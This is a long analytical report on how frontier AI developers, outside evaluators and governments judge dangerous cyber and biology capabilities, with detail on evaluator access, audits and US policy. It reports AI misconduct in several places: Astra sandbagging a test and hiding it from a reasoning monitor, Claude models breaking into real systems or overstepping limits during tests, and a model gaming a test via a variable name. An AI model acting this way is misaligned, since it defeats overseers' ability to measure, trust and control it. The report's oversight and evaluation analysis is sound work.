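If Irregular used "fully hardened" to mean a current product with all its normal protections on, OpenAI's browser result shows that Astra can succeed against at least one such target. In that case, Irregular may have tested tougher products or given the model less time. If Irregular meant something stricter, the two companies were describing different things. Irregular could settle the question by running OpenAI's browser test in its own laboratory. Until then, its finding is a good reason to doubt that Astra can break into most hardened systems, but only weak evidence that it can't break into any.

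A shared definition would need to name the product, its version, the date of its last update and the protections that must be on. The simplest rule would be to require the manufacturer's default settings or a published security standard, and to list every exception. Testers should check that the required protections are on before the run, because OpenAI's experts discovered the missing browser protections only after Astra had succeeded.

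The definition should also specify the attacker's starting point and what counts as success, since controlling one process inside a browser is much less serious than controlling the whole computer. For a network, it should include whether anyone is watching for intruders. The time limit, token budget and number of attempts belong in the test report. They don't change how hardened the system is, but readers need to know how much effort the break-in took.

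### Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI combined evidence, much of it private, about its own model. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used only public evidence to try to judge whether Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability, as Anthropic had claimed. It considered finding flaws and exploiting them separately.

To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, which puts models on a common scale even if they have not all taken the same tests. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

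Pooling benchmarks requires many small judgements. The ExploitGym paper estimated that only 60–70% of the benchmark's flaws could lead to a full attack, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score. Claude Mythos Preview's 157 successes out of 898 therefore count as 27% instead of 17%. Epoch AI found that its results were not sensitive to the choice of maximum, as long as it was at least 50%.

Every public benchmark for finding flaws was saturated, so Epoch AI looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 organisations disclosed after some companies had received the model. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the companies had usage credits from Anthropic, so they may have found more flaws simply because they searched much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

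The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on their code before trying Claude Mythos Preview. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. One program is too small a sample to show whether the model is better, especially since curl's easier flaws had probably already been fixed. The counts from the 21 organisations also leave this unclear, because the model and the spending changed at the same time. A fairer test would give an older model and the new one the same budget and code.

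Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that the gain in finding them was uncertain. Keeping the two results separate is important when a threshold requires both abilities. Suppose one model finds a usable flaw in 90% of attempts and can exploit 10% of the flaws it finds, while another succeeds 50% of the time at each step. Both average 50%, but the first completes an attack 9% of the time and the second 25% of the time.

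The seven-month lead also cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, because no framework defines its threshold as a score on this index. The lead is more useful as a warning, since a developer that sees a model jump well ahead of the trend has good reason to start expensive expert tests early.

### Acting when a crossing cannot be ruled out

One approach is to apply the safeguards for a threshold as soon as the developer can no longer show that the model is below it. Weak or conflicting evidence therefore leads to more protection. OpenAI took this approach with Astra, strengthening the model's safeguards in August, more than three weeks before it decided that the model was Critical.

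Anthropic had used the rule for biology in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. The threshold concerned helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that earlier models crossed it. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model crossed the threshold.

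OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra's biological abilities. It ran four tests of laboratory knowledge for the High level and published a cutoff for each, based on how well experts did. Astra exceeded three of the four cutoffs, so as a precaution OpenAI treated the model as High. It noted that later laboratory trials with people might change that decision.

One of those three results depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the 80% cutoff. It refused many of the other questions, and counting those refusals as correct raised its score to 90%. OpenAI was applying the cannot-rule-out rule to a single test by assuming that the model could have answered correctly every question it refused. This assumption probably overstates the model's knowledge, but counting refusals as wrong could seriously understate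 it.

The system card gives no cutoffs for its cyber tests, so readers have only the results and OpenAI's overall conclusion. For biology, they can see why OpenAI treated Astra as High and could dispute the numbers.

The rule's weakness is that a developer has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, because nobody can reduce the probability of a dangerous ability to zero. OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had found a zero-day in Irregular's tests. Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. OpenAI may well be right about Sol, but it has not said how sure it had to be before ruling out the Critical level.

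### False alarms and misses

How much doubt is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose precautions cost C and, without them, a model that has crossed the threshold would cause an expected loss of L. If the precautions would prevent all of that loss, they are worth taking when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds C/L.

In a hypothetical case, delay and restricted access would cost $500 million. If a model that has crossed the threshold has a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster without these precautions, the expected loss is $2 billion, and the developer should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds 25%. If the chance of disaster is 10%, the developer should act above 2.5%. If the precautions would then prevent only half the loss, that cutoff doubles to 5%. Under assumptions like these, a developer can reasonably act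 on evidence that a scientist would consider weak, but the cutoff depends heavily on the estimate of harm.

A false alarm mainly hurts legitimate users. The interruptions OpenAI warned of could affect even tasks with no obvious connection to security, and limits on advanced security work can greatly hinder defenders. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Anthropic's programme that the best models had done a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks.

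The rule did not cause all of Astra's delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and presumably would have done so whatever Astra's rating.

A missed threshold crossing is usually harder to reverse than a false alarm, because a developer can loosen its filters but cannot undo an attack or recover a stolen model. At the Critical level, a miss can also cause harm before the model is released. If the company had waited until 1 September to act, staff could have run a Critical model for weeks without the required controls.

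A developer loses sales when it raises a false alarm, but when it misses a dangerous capability, most of the loss falls on the hospitals, companies and others that criminals attack. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore demand stronger evidence before acting than the public would want. This is a good reason for a framework to state the acceptable level of doubt in advance.

A developer can introduce the precautions in stages. Isolating a model and monitoring its work take relatively little effort, so the developer can start doing both on weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence before restricting customers. OpenAI roughly did this, tightening its internal controls in August and restricting customers' access in September.

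Using the rule often can make a threshold less informative. By mid-November, OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, the highest level in its framework. If OpenAI gives every new model that rating, the rating will no longer show which ones need extra care.

### Arguments that a model lacks an ability

Before the strongest models became good at hacking, a developer could justify a release by arguing that its model was incapable of a serious attack. In November 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI* set out how to make that argument as a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already use safety cases in fields such as nuclear power.

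The template starts with the claim that the model's hacking ability does not create an unacceptable risk. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, one for each way the model could cause serious harm. For each claim, the developer chooses proxy tasks to represent steps in the real attack, describes the test conditions, and presents the results. A critic can then see which claim each piece of evidence supports and which claims have no evidence.

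For example, a developer might argue that a model cannot help a criminal gang shut down a power company because the attack requires moving through a well-defended network, and the model cannot get through even a small, poorly defended one. If this proxy task is easier than the real step, and the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed, failure is good evidence that the model would also fail at the attack. But the developer must make this case for every route to the harm.

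As scores rise, developers lose the evidence for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Once Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a weakly defended company, a developer could no longer cite failure on that range for a model of similar ability. The developer then needs a harder proxy, although success on the range does not prove that the model can shut down a power company. AISI's next major attempt at a harder proxy, Zero Energy, did not stop Astra in any completed run, and Irregular's seven unsolved Elite challenges are too few to replace it.

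Each new argument also holds for less time. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own by how long a human expert would need to do them. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If dangerous attacks require tasks four times as long as a model can complete, the safety margin would last 16 months at the slower rate and about 9 at the faster one.

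A model can also score low by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is not evidence that it hides its abilities on its own initiative. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably, so a low score from Astra is less reassuring than the same score from an older model.

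Inability arguments are still used for less capable models and for harder thresholds. OpenAI decided that Astra was not Critical in biology because it scored below the cutoff on all four current tests. One test involved predicting how small changes would affect a well-studied human protein. OpenAI considers this easier than designing something new, so a low score suggests that the model would struggle with the harder task. The 2024 template uses the same reasoning. The cutoffs are less firmly established than those for the High level. OpenAI calls them preliminary and based most of them partly on a survey of 14 experts.

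Another biology test shows that a low score can be misleading. Astra scored 0% at identifying proteins that would bind to a target, although the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. A version of Astra trained not to refuse also scored 0%, so refusals cannot explain the drop. OpenAI had already decided to retire the test, partly because some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a variable's name how many correct answers to expect.

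For hacking, OpenAI now argues that its safeguards make Astra safe enough to release, and no longer argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability. An internal report sets out the safeguards argument, and OpenAI's leaders relied on it when they approved the launch. The public version is a summary because the full report contains details that could help attackers.

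## What outside evaluators can check and whether developers respond

Most readers have to trust the unpublished parts of OpenAI's safeguards argument, but a third-party evaluator may be able to repeat the developer's tests, run separate tests, review the evidence behind the developer's conclusion, or audit whether the company followed its own framework. These checks catch different mistakes, and a statement that outside experts assessed a model could refer to any of them.

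### What each kind of check can catch

Repeating a test catches errors in how the developer ran it. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and an outsider with the same tasks, scaffold and budget gets 40%. The developer may have had a broken tool, tested a version of the model that refused some of the tasks, or published an unrepresentative run. But repeating the test cannot show that the developer chose the wrong one. If a model can pass the tasks without being dangerous, or be dangerous and still fail them, both testers will get the same misleading score.

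Separate tests can reveal abilities that the developer did not look for. AISI's work on Zero Energy did this for the novel-attack half of OpenAI's Critical definition, about which OpenAI had published little. But disagreements between separate tests are hard to interpret, as Irregular's and OpenAI's different results on hardened targets showed.

An outside reviewer can check whether a developer's conclusion follows from its evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", that the sample was small, and that people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Rerunning Anthropic's benchmarks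 would not have exposed these problems. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

An outside reviewer normally sees only what the developer provides, but preparing that material can help the developer find problems it had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting material for METR, the company noticed that its search had missed a set of transcripts. These contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

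A compliance audit checks whether the company did what it promised. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. A capability evaluation would not have revealed it, because nothing was wrong with the model. A test of the filters might have shown that they worked well. An auditor could have found the lapse by listing every route to the model and checking which ones had filters.

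A company can comply fully with a weak framework. For example, Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold, so an auditor checking compliance with it could not assess whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed one.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the system around it and of the company's governance. The paper is about audits by a company's own staff, but the trade-offs it describes also apply to outside evaluators. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities. They also cost the most, go out of date fastest and interfere most with releases. A company could therefore have its procedures audited once or twice a year, but would need to have each important new model tested.

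### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an outside evaluator's access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. Black-box access to the model lets evaluators send prompts and read the replies, and may include the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further. White-box access adds full access to the internal activity and to the signals that training uses to adjust the model. The paper combines model access, information and time into three overall access levels.

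| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with versions that do not refuse and filters that evaluators can switch off | General description of training topics, tools and safeguards; the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training and the probability of each possible next token | Adds detailed test methods and the settings of the released product | At least 20 business days |
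| AL3 | White-box | Adds full internal test reports and transcripts, the contents of the training data, and the design of the developer's scaffold | More than 20 business days |

The 20-day figure comes from a European code of practice. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short to meet even the lowest level. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. They relied on public information, so some evaluators may have had better access than was publicly known.

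An evaluator's level of access can change its verdict. Suppose a developer sets a cutoff of 40% on 100 hacking tasks, and its model holds back when a task looks like a test. An evaluator with AL1 access switches off the filters, uses the version that doesn't refuse, and tries many prompts, and the model scores 25%. The model's reasoning shows nothing suspicious, so the evaluator reports that the model is below the cutoff. With AL2 access, the evaluator could also train the model briefly on similar tasks. If the model then solved 55% of the original set, the sudden improvement would suggest it had the ability all along. The "not crossed" verdict at AL1 would be wrong even though the evaluator used its access correctly.

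The developer might have prevented the same error by telling the evaluator that its own team scored 50%. The evaluator would then have known that something was missing from its test. METR used a simple version of this safeguard with GPT-5 in 2025, when it sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model and the tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the answers made it more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. However, evaluators usually can't verify such assurances.

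Extra access of one kind doesn't fully make up for too little of another. More weeks of prompting may never reveal an ability that a little training would. An evaluator with three days will not get through thousands of pages of internal test results, however complete they are. At AISI, two weeks of scaffold work raised one model's score, and an evaluator with only one week could not have done that work.

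Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Token probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator who trains a model to bypass its safeguards learns how to do it. Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, using temporary accounts and recording what evaluators do. They consider AL2 clearly feasible.

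The access an evaluator needs depends on the verdict. A model's success at a task is stronger evidence than its failure, so black-box access can be enough to show that a model has crossed a cyber threshold, but AL2 looks like a sensible minimum for concluding that it hasn't.

### Payment, choice and the right to publish

An evaluator with excellent access may still have reasons to be lenient with a company. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Several companies would pay into a pooled fund, ideally with someone else assigning the evaluators, so that no evaluator would lose income by criticising a particular company.

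METR took no payment for its work inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data, but this is a much weaker tie than a fee. Even an unpaid evaluator may still depend on the company, because it needs access to do its work.

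The developer also usually chooses the evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and mentions early talks with other organisations. Anthropic's criteria of expertise and financial independence are good, but many organisations could meet them, and a company that applies the criteria itself can still pass over its harshest critics.

What the public learns from an outside review depends on its confidentiality terms. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact anything, but it used neither right. Even so, an evaluator who knows the company can block a review may phrase it more gently, and readers would not be able to tell.

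Anthropic has since given up the veto for METR's new team. It can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Syzov (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks.

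Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects that comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR discloses that some of its employees have close friends at AI companies, and it works in a building that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

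METR has repeatedly published unfavourable judgements of Anthropic's evidence, which counts against the suspicion that these ties make it uncritical. But Anthropic could dismiss METR after a bad report, which a bank cannot do to its examiners, so the concern about authority remains.

Cotra, who works at METR, proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, along with how they analysed it. Other scientists could then judge whether an evaluator was competent and spot a biased report more easily. This helps with the problems of companies choosing and paying their own evaluators, because a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Publishing evidence works less well for tests of hacking ability, where the best evidence may be a working attack on software that people still use.

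### Grading the assurance

An "audit" can be three weeks of testing or several years of supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, with each higher level indicating that an audit deserves more confidence.

At the lowest level, limited assurance, an auditor typically spends a few weeks on one AI system. The auditor can use several versions of the model and sees a small amount of private information. Moderate assurance takes months at least. It covers the company's practices as well as its models, and requires grey-box access, interviews with staff, unredacted safety cases and some continuous monitoring. For high assurance, a lead auditor with white-box access works with the company for several years and has the authority to examine anything of concern.

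METR's October review would not qualify even as limited assurance, because METR worked only from a document. Its longer project at Anthropic came closer to moderate assurance. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. But they investigated only the speed of AI research, not the company's safety practices as a whole.

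An auditor new to the company could offer only limited assurance in the short time between the end of training and a release. Moderate assurance would have to come later or from a team that already knew the company. The assurance levels also mostly measure access and effort. An auditor could spend six months with excellent access and still use a poor test, so readers would need to see the methods as well as the level.

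### METR's October 2026 review

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what a careful reader can learn from a developer's evidence alone. The review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, but a reviewer could use the same method to check a developer's judgment about whether a model has crossed a cyber-capability threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims to support the company's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. In February, Anthropic had called this risk very low. Among other things, the report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called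 Model 2.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or successful alignment training. If so, the argument for low risk will weaken as models become more capable.

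They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", because they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose the methods would produce a "low risk" result 95% of the time when the risk really is low, and 70% of the time when it is high. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, so a "low risk" result would provide little evidence that the risk is low, even if the report were entirely accurate.

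Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Something similar happened with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Doubling the pace of progress is one way to cross it, and in the public version of the same report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

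METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the decision was.

METR could say this because it had seen the private figures, but it could not show readers all the evidence for its judgement. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

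In both cases, the withheld material was less reassuring than the public version. Two cases from one company don't establish a pattern, and a reviewer is more likely to mention a discrepancy than a match. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. So withheld evidence doesn't always affect the conclusions, but a reader can't tell when it does unless somebody outside the company has seen it.

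This kind of review could clear up some doubts about Astra. A reviewer with the full records of OpenAI's expert-led tests could report that the model succeeded on, say, six of nine hardened targets, and list which protections were on, without naming the products.

### What happens after a bad result

An outside check makes a model safer only if someone acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard University's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines how companies respond to these checks. Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote the paper on access levels, and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

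The researchers then kept only the adverse findings, which they defined as those that were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of the 211 that remained, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

The researchers counted a company's action as a response only if it was a specific mitigation in proportion to the problem, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the action publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 significant findings (86%).

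These rules are strict because, without the attribution, the researchers would have had to guess why a company made a change. A company that learns of a flaw in May and releases a safer model in September may have fixed the flaw because of the evaluator, or may have been planning the change anyway. But the rules also mean that the 86% includes any company that fixed a problem quietly, described the fix in a system card without crediting the evaluator, or had good reasons to reject the finding.

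Private fixes may be common in hacking. If an evaluator finds a way around a model's filters, the developer may not want to draw attention to it, since the same method could work on a rival's model. Nobody knows how many of the 154 findings led to private fixes. If half did, the share without any fix would fall from 86% to 43%. The study also covers only published reports, so it misses problems that developers corrected after evaluators reported them privately before a release, and developers may respond best in those cases.

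There are fewer than 179 independent cases, because one report can contain several findings and a company may address all of them together or none of them. The findings also cover every kind of risk, so the 86% is not an estimate for cyber-offence.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that outsiders usually cannot confirm whether a company responded, but much weaker evidence that companies ignore evaluators' findings. The lack of confirmation is a serious problem in itself, because evaluators don't know whether to test for a flaw again and customers cannot tell whether the product is still affected.

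Governments were not much more responsive, at least in public. The researchers documented some policy use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended similar formal procedures for AI to ensure that findings get a response, problems are fixed and the fixes are checked.

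Developers could voluntarily reply to each serious finding by a fixed date, stating whether they accept it and whether they have changed anything. If the details could help attackers, the developer could publish only this reply and let the evaluator confirm any fix privately. Software companies already handle security flaws in a similar way, receiving a private report first and publishing a notice after the repair.

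### The case for leaving the verdict with developers

None of these checks lets an outsider decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Developers have a serious argument for keeping that decision to themselves, based on access, speed, skill and secrecy.

The developer has the model's complete training history, every earlier version and all the failed tests, while an outside evaluator gets only a selection of these. The developer can also act immediately. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra after a few days of testing, but AISI's supporting result came nearly four months later, and METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to study a single question. If OpenAI had needed to wait for an outside verdict, it might have left Astra under weaker controls until then.

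Developers also know how to get the best performance out of their own models, and outsiders make mistakes that can hurt people. The four break-ins that Anthropic found all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a faulty setup connected Claude to the internet although the instructions described a simulation. Anthropic later said that Claude Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in 9 of 43 runs in AISI's July incident. Each additional organisation that tests a powerful model with its safeguards off adds to the risk of such incidents.

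Finally, a leak of the working attacks behind a cyber determination could do the damage that the threshold is meant to prevent.

The argument from access is the weakest of these, because outsiders lack access mainly when developers don't give it to them. Anthropic now says it wants to close the gap between what it knows and what evaluators know, and METR's researchers already have tools similar to those Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Some gap will remain, since the people who built a model know things that aren't in any document, but it can be much smaller than it was when evaluators got a week of access.

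The need for speed is a better argument for letting developers act without outside approval, but only when they are adding safeguards. A developer that suspects its model has crossed a threshold should add them immediately. It has less reason to hurry when it wants to declare that a model has not crossed one, apart from the cost of a delayed release. Evaluators could reduce that cost by working inside the company before the model is finished.

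There may not be enough outside evaluators to review every important model. METR's eleven-week project took about 27 person-weeks. If five companies each released six important models a year and every one needed a review of that size, the reviews would take about 825 person-weeks, or the full-time work of 18 specialists. A large AI company employs far more people than that, but 18 may be a large share of the qualified people who don't already work at one.

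Developers are probably better than outside evaluators at drawing out a model's abilities, but they aren't obviously better at judging their own evidence. Anthropic miscounted a survey answer, overlooked a set of transcripts and failed to apply its biological filters to one group of users for eleven months. These were ordinary mistakes, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapses it found. But a second reader is good at catching such mistakes, and doesn't need to be better than the developer at hacking to do so.

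Some details need to stay secret, which is a reason to limit what evaluators publish but not to let the developer decide alone. METR read Anthropic's private report and published its own conclusion without the sensitive details. The public must then trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is still an improvement, since METR does not earn money when a model goes on sale, but it makes the evaluator's independence much more important.

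It is therefore safe to let a developer declare on its own that a model has crossed a threshold or may have, because the declaration brings more protection and the company bears much of the harm if it is wrong. But when a developer concludes that a model is below the threshold, an evaluator with at least AL2 access and the private evidence should state publicly whether it agrees, ideally before release. If a good evaluator then writes that a crossing is plausible, as METR did about Anthropic's research threshold, the developer should have to respond publicly. Under the present voluntary arrangements, the developer's verdict stands even if it doesn't respond.

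## Who decides under government programmes and laws

Governments can give someone other than the developer a say in whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. How much say depends on who sets the threshold, who runs the tests, who judges whether a model has crossed it, and who decides what happens to the model afterwards. Under OpenAI's framework, OpenAI controls all four. A new American programme lets an intelligence agency set a secret threshold, but no developer has to take part. European law leaves thresholds and tests mostly to developers, but a regulator can fine them or take a model off the market.

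### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several departments 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting White House officials and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency.

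Developers can voluntarily ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The government's access comes before the developer releases the model to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer.

The order is unclear about what the NSA director determines. The sentence granting the power follows one about setting the threshold, so on a literal reading the director sets the threshold and no one is assigned to judge whether a given model crosses it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads the power as covering individual models. It also notes that the order gives the decision to the defence establishment rather than a civilian agency such as the Commerce Department, and that officials will probably run the process as a classified intelligence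 function, without public rulemaking.

The Commerce Department already had a testing programme. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported in May that the department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements earlier. Under the new order, Commerce's standards agency, NIST, has only a consulting role.

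A designation has no compulsory consequences. The order rules out using this section of the order to create a mandatory licence, and gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. A developer that disagrees with the NSA therefore cannot appeal under the order, and neither can anyone who thinks the NSA has missed a dangerous model. The designation also doesn't overrule the developer's own determination. The NSA could designate a model as covered while OpenAI rated it below Critical, and both could be right because they apply different thresholds.

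The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the programme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

The government may want to use the models it tests. Three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). An agency that hopes to use a model has reason to test it thoroughly, but also to avoid upsetting its supplier.

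### What is known about the August framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The framework is supposed to identify the trusted partners and to set rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property for the period when the government has a model. The official would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

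The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the order does not classify the framework. The official replied that this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Forlini (2026) reported the next day that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only selected companies would know the details. Hale (2026) reported that federal agencies were sued over the framework in September.

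The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may still share their models with other governments. At least one company evidently could, because the British institute AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

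### Pressure outside the voluntary process

The government has restricted models without using the order's procedure. In June, it briefly caused chaos by banning foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). The Congressional Research Service, apparently describing the same episode, writes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability. Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the federal government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration.

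*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Just Security argues that a real licensing system would need either an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new law from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block a system that had neither. These positions are compatible, because the order creates no licence but a company that has seen the government restrict a rival's model has good reason to cooperate.

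In practice, American officials can sometimes override a developer's decision to release a model. But they don't have to publish a test result or explain which threshold the model crossed, so the developer and the public can't tell what would have led to a different decision.

Some members of Congress want a compulsory system. Senator Josh Hawley's bill would have the Energy Department conduct mandatory reviews of advanced models, according to Roll Call (2026). The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes independent audits and security testing.

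### How much secrecy is justified

Besides contamination and the danger of publishing working attacks, the NSA has its own reason to keep its benchmark secret. A threshold should reflect what attackers can already do, and the best information about foreign governments' hackers comes from spying on them. The NSA can use that information to judge whether a model would help such hackers, which a private company mostly can't. Publishing the resulting threshold might reveal which foreign operations the NSA had been watching.

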